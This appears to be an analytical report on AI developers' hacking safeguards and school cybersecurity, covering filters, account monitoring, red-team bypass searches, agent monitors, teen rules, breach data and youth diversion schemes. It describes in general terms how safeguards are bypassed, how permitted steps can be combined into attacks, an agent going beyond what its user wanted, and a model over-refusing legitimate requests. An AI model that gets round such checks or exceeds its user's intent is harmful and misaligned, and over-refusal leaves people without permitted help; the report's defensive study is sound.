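Monitoring a whole account can reveal patterns that a single message doesn't show, such as a pupil trying twenty versions of the same request in one evening. When OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, it makes Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests and monitors more of the user's conversations together. Account monitoring works only after suspicious requests have accumulated, and by then the model may have answered some of them. OpenAI also can't monitor what a user asks another company's model.

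Some accounts get a more thorough automated review, and a person then reviews a few of those. The reviewer can notice that the pupil named his school and complained about his maths mark, but can't easily tell whether he was joking or has already tried anything.

The developer can then act against the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows it to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can take similar measures and may also invite the user to apply for verified access. Neither company lists reporting users to the police among its measures, though either could presumably do so if a user's messages suggested a real crime. A banned user can still switch to another company's model or an open-weight one.

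### The same question from a technician and an intruder

Some requests are dual-use, meaning that the same answer can serve both defence and attack. For example, instructions for getting into a server without the administrator's password would help a school technician whose predecessor left without handing it over, but they would also help an intruder.

According to Anthropic, what matters is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The question includes neither fact, and a claim such as "I am the school's technician" is weak evidence because anyone can type it and the model cannot check with the school. Months of ordinary questions about printers and backups would be better evidence, but a pupil might be using the technician's unlocked computer.

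A false alarm blocks the technician, who may lose an afternoon or have to call the manufacturer, while a miss helps the intruder. Making a filter stricter usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation, found both effects when it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

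Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters stricter than those of its earlier models, so they block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. False alarms occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's tests before launch, according to *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5 model talk about* (2026). Across millions of sessions, that could still mean many thousands of interruptions. Users may also have to wait for permission. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton says that Claude Code blocked his request and that Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

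### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent people if very few users intend a crime. In a hypothetical month, a million people use a model, and 100 of them want to break into a system illegally. The filter flags 95% of those 100 and 1% of everyone else. A second check then looks only at the flagged accounts, keeping the flag on 90% of the would-be intruders and clearing 98% of the innocent users.

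| Stage | Would-be intruders | Innocent users | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 99.99% |
| After the filter | 95 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 200 | 70% |

The filter wrongly flags only 1% of innocent users, but there are so many innocent users that the ones it flags outnumber the intruders it catches by about 105 to one. The second check cuts the accounts people have to read from about 10,000 to fewer than 300, most of which still belong to innocent users. This check would probably do worse in practice, because the innocent people who set off a hacking filter tend to be technicians and security students, whose questions resemble an attacker's.

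A developer that told schools or the police about everyone its filter flagged would therefore accuse about 105 innocent people for each guilty one. Under Anthropic's policy, a block alone does not mean that the user has broken the company's rules. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" in a field with so many legitimate uses. Both companies have milder responses than a ban, which makes sense when a flag is weak evidence.

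### What the models of autumn 2026 block

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale after the government's order, it published a detailed list of what the model's hacking filters cover.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, removing stolen data, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking in with permission, attacks on passwords, writing exploits | Block |
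| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Installing patches, reading logs, learning about past flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

In July 2026, Anthropic also blocked the first two categories on its Opus and Sonnet models, but security professionals could apply to have the high-risk dual-use block lifted. The October rules for verified users also forbid physical damage, election interference and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block work it has approved.

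OpenAI blocks anyone outside its trusted-access programme from using its models to search for flaws automatically on a large scale or to build chains of exploits. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that shows a flaw is real) and 7.4% of tasks in which security testers imitate an attacker. When OpenAI tested Astra with the settings of Daybreak Blue, the tier for ordinary defensive work, the figures rose to 92% and 76.9%, so the standard safeguards account for most of Astra's failures on both kinds of task. They are less effective against requests that look like ordinary IT support, because developers want the models to answer most of those.

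### Tests of the safeguards

OpenAI also tested, with the filters switched off, how often its models refuse prompts designed to trick them. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 79.8% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the prompts to fool its earlier models, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably exaggerates the improvement. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest model in the family, refused 87.5%, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

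Testers have bypassed developers' filters, and the developers conclude they cannot rule out every bypass and must rely on several layers of protection and quick repairs. OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has some bypasses that work on many different requests, and it aims to make finding them slow and expensive. Its own automated search, part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, found new ways to make the model help with exploits, and OpenAI then added safeguards against them. Four outside firms found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to work on enough forbidden tasks without making the model much less capable.

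Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal bypass. This doesn't conflict with reports of the bypass that apparently prompted the US government's June order, because a bypass may work on only a few kinds of request. Such a narrow bypass may be of little use to an attacker who needs a model for every step of a long operation, but it may be enough for a pupil stuck at one step.

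Anthropic has proposed scoring the severity of a bypass from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A bypass gets the highest mark for capability if it gives experts serious help, and a lower mark if it helps only novices.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been rated severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale is a sensible way to decide which bypass to fix first, but it is less suited to judging the risk to a school with poorly maintained systems. The school may still have flaws that others patched years ago, and a beginner may need a model's help to exploit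 even a well-known one.

### Why beginners get stuck more often

Safeguards may stop beginners more often than experts because beginners reveal more about their plans and know less about hacking. The 15-year-old asks for the whole attack and says whose grades he wants to change. An expert knows which components he needs and can ask for one that has a legitimate use, as the Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's report did with ChatGPT. He can also write any part the model refuses to write, while a beginner who is refused one part out of five may have nothing that works.

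The evidence for this is mostly indirect, though refusals slowed participants in RAND's trial. The advantage could disappear once somebody publishes a working bypass, since a beginner can copy it without understanding it. Developers therefore have to fix known bypasses quickly, and OpenAI has staff on call at all hours to do so.

Agents complicate this because a beginner no longer has to know the components. He can state a goal and let the agent divide it into steps. If he states the goal honestly, the filters have a clear request to block, but a series of innocent-looking tasks is much harder to judge. Listing a school's staff and checking whether its login page works are both ordinary tasks, and together they might be preparation for a break-in or part of building the school's new website.

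OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful, and says it therefore assesses the risk of the whole operation. But an agent leaves a fuller record than a chatbot, because the developer can check the commands it ran as well as what the user wrote.

OpenAI has another monitor for Astra that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause the work if the agent seems to be going beyond what the user wanted. This could help if an agent sent to one school's system started accessing somebody else's. It isn't designed to stop a break-in that the pupil asked for, because the agent would be following his instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step beforehand, so some harm may happen before it intervenes.

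### Age rules

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, or whatever age a country requires for consent, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's or guardian's permission, according to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Teens añade protecciones y herramientas de estudio para menores*. The 15-year-old may therefore use ChatGPT with that permission, but he is too young for Daybreak.

Since August 18, 2026, teenagers who use ChatGPT should get a special version of it. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It can also use an age the user has already verified, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens*.

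The age estimate can draw on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. OpenAI admits that the estimate is sometimes wrong. Adults misclassified as teenagers can correct the error through an outside company, Persona, with a live photo or an official document, depending on the country. But a teenager has no reason to report being classified as an adult, which may well happen if they use a parent's account.

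The published protections for teenagers don't concern hacking. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexually explicit or graphic content. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI groups dangerous activities with age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, which suggests the term doesn't cover breaking into a computer. The other five categories in those tests are sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore and self-harm. So teenagers appear to get the same hacking safeguards as adults without verified access.

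His parents are also unlikely to find out from ChatGPT. They can link their account to his, set hours when he can't use it and receive warnings in a few high-risk situations, but they can't read his conversations. Either he or they can unlink the accounts. The teenage version is meant to detect when a pupil wants to avoid doing his homework and steer him towards working through it. Diario TI notes that there isn't yet enough independent evidence to show how well the protections work.

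OpenAI could fairly easily extend the teenage version's restrictions to hacking, because it already has a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, under which the model refuses most dual-use requests. This would mainly hinder young people with legitimate interests, such as pupils practising for contests like picoCTF, who ask many questions that would look like an attacker's. A narrower rule could allow teenagers general explanations and practice exercises but rule out help with any live system, including their school's. The model would still have to distinguish real systems from exercises, and a pupil could claim that his school's server was an exercise.

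## Protecting schools and dealing with young offenders

Developers' safeguards don't stop a pupil who uses an open-weight model or reads a password off a note on a teacher's desk, so the school's own defences have to deal with both. Which defences matter most depends on how people get into school systems today and how much AI changes that.

### How people get into school systems today

Pupils who breach school systems often use someone else's login. *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), analyses 215 reports from January 2022 to August 2024 of data breaches in education caused by insiders with legitimate access. Pupils and students caused 57% of the breaches. Stolen login details caused 30%, and students were responsible for 97% of those, often after guessing a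 weak password or finding one written down. Insiders used sophisticated techniques to get past security controls in only 5% of the breaches.

Based on those percentages, students caused about 123 of the breaches and used stolen logins in about 63 of them, roughly half. Most of the other causes were just as ordinary. Staff left devices unattended, let students use them, sent data to their own devices or set up access rights wrongly.

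In one case, a college student used a staff login to get into records on more than 9,000 people. In another, three pupils in Year 11 (aged 15 or 16) wanted to test their skills and broke into a system with data on more than 1,400 students. They used password-breaking tools from the internet, and two of them belonged to a hackers' forum.

The sample includes only breaches that a school noticed and reported. Skilled intruders are probably better at going unnoticed, so the true share of sophisticated breaches may be higher than 5%. The figures also leave out attacks by outsiders and end before current AI agents existed.

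US figures cover a wider range of attacks. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps public bodies with security, collected data from more than 5,000 school organisations. It reported that cyber threats had affected 82% of them between July 2023 and December 2024, and it counted about 9,300 confirmed incidents. "Affected" is a broad category and doesn't necessarily mean that intruders reached pupils' records.

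Former employees can do more damage than most pupils because their accounts often have wider permissions. Ezekiel Potter, a senior IT support specialist, lost his job at the Saydel district in Iowa in April 2023 but still had working login details. His attacks lasted from May 14, 2023, until at least January 16, 2025, according to the indictment described by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa. SC Media's *Former IT employee sentenced to 21 months for school district cyberattack* reports that he reset accounts, cut staff off from teaching platforms and disabled management of the district's Apple devices for about a week.

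Potter pleaded guilty, and on June 11, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $60,000. According to DysruptionHub's *Former Saydel schools IT worker sentenced for Iowa cyber sabotage* (2026), the district has about 1,400 students in three schools, so the payment comes to about $43 per student.

### What AI changes

AI helps least with the simplest break-ins, because a pupil who knows a teacher's password can log in without it. If AI had tripled the number of sophisticated breaches in the ICO's sample, from about 11 to about 33, and changed nothing else, they would still have made up only 14% of the total. Sophisticated breaches would have to increase sixfold to match the number caused by stolen logins.

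A count of breaches doesn't show how serious each one is, however. One teacher's login may give access to a few classes, while a flaw in the main server may give access to everything. AI can also help people steal logins. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Voortgangsbrief integrale aanpak cybercrime* (2026) reports that account takeover cases rose from 607 in 2024 to 1,742 in 2025. Nearly all of these takeovers begin with phishing, which AI makes faster and harder to detect. The figures cover organisations of all kinds and don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

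AI probably increases the risk to schools most through unpatched software and outside suppliers. Models can now exploit a flaw within hours of the patch's release, and suppliers like PowerSchool hold many districts' records.

Beginners could already buy help with an attack. Dutch police and prosecutors report that ready-made tools, stolen data and services let novices mount complex attacks, according to DutchNews (2026). But a pupil has to find the sellers, pay them and trust them not to cheat him. He avoids all that if he uses an AI agent from an ordinary company, so AI may matter more to a pupil with a grudge than to someone who already knows where to find the sellers.

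### Defences against each step

Multifactor authentication stops an intruder who has only a password, so it would have blocked many of the break-ins in the ICO's sample. It becomes more valuable as AI makes convincing phishing messages easier to produce. Typed codes protect less well than physical security keys, because a teacher can be tricked into typing the code, as well as the password, into a fake login page. At an assumed $30 each, keys for 150 staff would cost $4,500, and the school would also have to spend time replacing lost ones.

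Persuading staff to use two-factor authentication may be harder than paying for it. The Dutch ministry reports that people often skip the second factor because it adds a step, and that many find the idea technical. Practising on a mock-up helped people over 65 set it up on their email accounts. A district could try the same exercise at a staff meeting.

Closing old accounts would probably have prevented most of the damage in Saydel. AI makes this slightly more valuable, because an agent can test a long list of old logins to find one that still works. Closing accounts costs almost nothing, but the office has to tell the technician when someone leaves. If the technician is the one leaving, someone else needs to know how to close his accounts and change any passwords he shared.

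AI raises the value of prompt patching more than that of any other defense, but keeping up is a heavy burden for a small district. The district can make the work more manageable by removing software it no longer uses and patching internet-facing systems first.

Limiting how much one account can download slows an intruder who has already got in. If a staff login could open only 200 records a day, copying 9,000 would take 45 days instead of perhaps a few minutes. The limit applies equally to an expert, a beginner and an AI agent, though an agent could stay just below it for weeks. The setting may cost nothing if the student information system includes it, but a few staff will need exceptions for end-of-year reports. A download limit doesn't stop a pupil from changing one grade. An automatic message to the teacher whenever a grade changes would be cheap and probably more useful for that.

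A district can't patch or monitor its supplier's computers, so it has to rely on the contract. It can require multifactor authentication for support staff, access only for as long as a repair takes, quick notice of a breach and the deletion of old records. These terms matter more as AI makes suppliers easier to attack. Deleting old records is especially worthwhile because nobody can steal data that the supplier no longer has. A small district has little bargaining power and may need to negotiate with others or through its state. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require some of these protections by law from December 2027, when it begins to apply to digital products sold there.

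Backups let a school recover after an intruder deletes or locks its files. They work equally well when an AI agent did the damage, even if the user never intended it, provided the agent couldn't reach the backup, so one copy should be offline. The main requirements are storage and the time to check that the school can restore its files. Backups don't help with stolen data, and the Dutch ministry describes a shift from locking files to stealing them and threatening to publish them. Dutch police have found that paying the ransom doesn't guarantee that the criminals delete the data.

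A small district that can't do everything should probably start by requiring a second login factor and closing old accounts, because these steps are cheap and block the most common ways in. Patching comes next, and AI has made it riskier to delay.

### Money and help for small districts

US federal funding for school cybersecurity has been patchy. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission created a pilot programme worth up to $200 million over three years to help schools and libraries pay for security. It chose about 700 participants from more than 2,700 applicants. The Center for Internet Security also runs a service that warns state and local bodies, including schools, about attacks. Federal funding for that service ended in September 2025, and the centre switched to paid membership, which small districts with no security budget are among the least able to afford.

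Some protection can reach schools without the schools doing any work. The Dutch government has tested a shield that shows internet users a warning page before they open a known malicious website. Internet providers that join must offer it free. In a pilot from August 2025 to January 2026, the shield blocked more than two million attempted visits by just over 200,000 users, or about ten per user. Many of those visits might have been harmless, and the shield can't block a fake login page until somebody has added it to its list. But it protects teachers who click without thinking, which training often fails to do.

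AI tools can help a district too, even though most schools can't get the strongest restricted models. The Dutch ministry lists patching, monitoring, detecting attacks and responding to them as work that AI can automate. Automated monitoring could be especially valuable where nobody watches the network at night. A system that can also lock accounts would stop an intruder sooner, but a false alarm could keep a teacher from taking the morning register. Somebody also has to set the tool up and read its reports, so a district without a technician would gain little from free access.

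### How old the offenders are

According to the FBI, the average age at arrest in the United States is 19 for cybercrime and 37 for all crime (reported in Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026, *Experts warn kids being groomed to hack*). Like the Japanese cases, the cybercrime average covers only people the police caught, so it doesn't show that most cybercriminals are teenagers.

A count by the security company Orange Cyberdefense of 418 publicly announced police actions between 2021 and mid-2025 produced very different results. People aged 35 to 44 accounted for 37% of cases, those aged 18 to 24 for 21%, and those aged 12 to 17 for fewer than 5%, according to ITPro's *The rise of teen hackers ‘makes for a good headline’*. The count probably includes too few teenagers, because authorities often keep cases against minors out of the news and prefer to announce large ones. Dutch figures from 2024 fall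 in between, with half of cybercrime suspects under 25, according to NL Times.

Motives also differ by age. Orange found that hacking was the most common offence among people aged 18 to 24, while those aged 35 to 44 most often committed extortion. A model that supplies technical skill but can't launder money may therefore be more useful to the younger group.

Surveys that ask children about their behaviour find far more offending than arrests do. Hammond's *Cyber Choices* reports that the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) found that one in five children aged 10 to 16 had done something illegal online, as had 25% of those who play games online. These offences include using a friend's saved card to buy something in a game. For hacking alone, the ICO cites a figure of about 5% of 14-year-olds admitting to it. That would be about ten pupils in a school with 200 of that age.

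### Recruitment through games

Some teenagers start hacking alone, and others have help from people they meet while gaming. New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime* draws on forum observations and conversations with people aged 18 to 30 to describe a typical path. A teenager asks for help with a game, or a stranger offers it. The two move to private messages, where the stranger shares a small program and sets an easy task, such as passing on a link. Teenagers who respond well join a closed group, where reputation and a sense of belonging keep them involved. Some later get a regular role and an invitation to more secretive groups.

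Matthew Lane, who later broke into PowerSchool, told Pradelli and Mettendorf that he started by making cheats for the game Roblox. He called it "easy money even though it's dirty". In the same article, Fergus Hay of The Hacking Games, a company that steers young hackers towards legal careers, claimed that every hacker is a gamer. Even if that were true, it would be weak evidence that gaming leads to hacking, because many teenagers play games and never hack anything.

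With an agent, recruiters could give real attacks to newcomers who would once have been useful only for simple tasks. A pupil could also use one to attack his school alone, without joining a group, and probably nobody would notice him beforehand. Adults already struggle to spot young offenders early. Floor Jansen of the Dutch police warned that young people can "develop a criminal career at lightspeed" before anyone realises, according to Government Technology's *Can interventions turn teens from cyber crime to cybersecurity*.

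### Diversion schemes

Diversion schemes try to turn young offenders away from crime before they get a criminal record, or at least before they reoffend. In the UK, the National Crime Agency coordinates a diversion scheme called Cyber Choices, which regional and local police teams deliver. The teams explain the law to young people and show them legal ways to use their skills.

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) follows 1,041 people whom police referred to the programme between December 2017 and April 2025. By September 2025, six of them (0.58%) had a proven new offence under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main hacking law. The table gives the figures for offences of any kind.

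| Age at referral | People | Proven new offence | National one-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 842 | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| 18 and over | 199 | 8.5% | 25.8% |

These results don't show that the programme works. The national rates cover people with a criminal record, while the people referred probably included many who had never been convicted. One was seven, too young to be convicted. People without convictions would be less likely to offend whether or not they took part. The NCA had no comparison group and doesn't claim that the programme caused the low rates, although it calls them a positive sign.

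The comparison for hacking offences is weaker still. The NCA compares its 0.58% with a survey in which 1.14% of teenagers reported persistent hacking, and calls the survey figure a conservative benchmark. But the survey can include offences that nobody detected, while the police database contains only proven ones. If police proved offences against one in ten hacking offenders, the six proven cases would mean about 60 people, or 5.8%. The margin of error on the 0.58% (0.3% to 1.3%) also includes the benchmark.

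Most young hackers may stop without help. Researchers estimate that only about 4% continue after age 20, according to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. If so, very few of a programme's participants could reoffend in the long run even if the programme had no effect.

The Dutch scheme Hack_Right is an alternative or additional punishment for offenders up to the age of 30. Only 44 people have started it, which is fewer than the government expected and too few to show whether it works. In an early evaluation, 17 of 18 participants said they had benefited, though some found the assignments too easy. The scheme's subsidy runs until the end of 2026. Another Dutch scheme, re_B00TCMP, has reached nearly 600 people aged 12 to 25 who have computer skills and seem at risk of offending.

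These schemes mostly look for talent. Dutch police give school talks that end with a test, and invite pupils who score high on both technical skill and risk to a free workshop on online risks and careers in security. A pupil who only told an AI agent to change his grade might fail the technical part of the test, and a career in security might not interest him. A clear explanation of what he had risked and whom he had harmed would be more useful to him.

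The United States has few schemes of this kind. In 2024 the FBI hoped schools, companies and nonprofits would take the lead, and one university was testing a free 12-week online course for young people who had committed minor cybercrimes.

### Whether punishment deters

The most relevant evidence on deterrence comes from research on services that flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Anyone can hire one for a few dollars, so customers don't need technical skill, much like beginners using an AI agent. Researchers at Cambridge and Strathclyde compared four kinds of police action against these attacks. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved* reports that shutting down the services and sending targeted warnings reduced attacks more sharply and for longer than well-publicised arrests did.

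The arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and sentences had no widespread effect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ad Targeting Gamers Successfully Cuts Cybercrime*. The researchers counted attacks, which could show whether a sentence deterred other people but not whether it stopped the person who went to prison. Other events during the period may also have affected the totals.

Lane told Pradelli and Mettendorf that he was thankful the FBI had caught him. That is a point in favour of catching people early, though he said it after he was sentenced and had been hacking for years before he was caught. Prison also does lasting harm, since a serious criminal record in the US can keep someone out of jobs and housing.

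Long sentences deter only people who know about them and expect to be caught. Dutch police investigated 370 suspects in ordinary cybercrime cases in 2025. That year, about 2.5 million people in the Netherlands fell victim to cybercrime or to online fraud, deception or intimidation. The two figures cover different offences, and one offender can have thousands of victims, but a teenager could reasonably guess that his chance of arrest was small. The Dutch government plans to raise the maximum sentences for hacking and for trading in stolen data because it thinks the current ones don't reflect the harm. That is a reason to punish serious offenders more, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that higher maximums will lead fewer 15-year-olds to try hacking.

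Warnings may work better because they reach people who are still deciding whether to attack. Several countries have bought search advertisements that explain the penalties to people looking for ways to attack a website. AI developers could add a similar warning when a model refuses to help a pupil break into his school's system, stating that this is a crime and listing places to practise hacking legally. This would cost almost nothing, but it would not reach a pupil whose open-weight model did what he asked.
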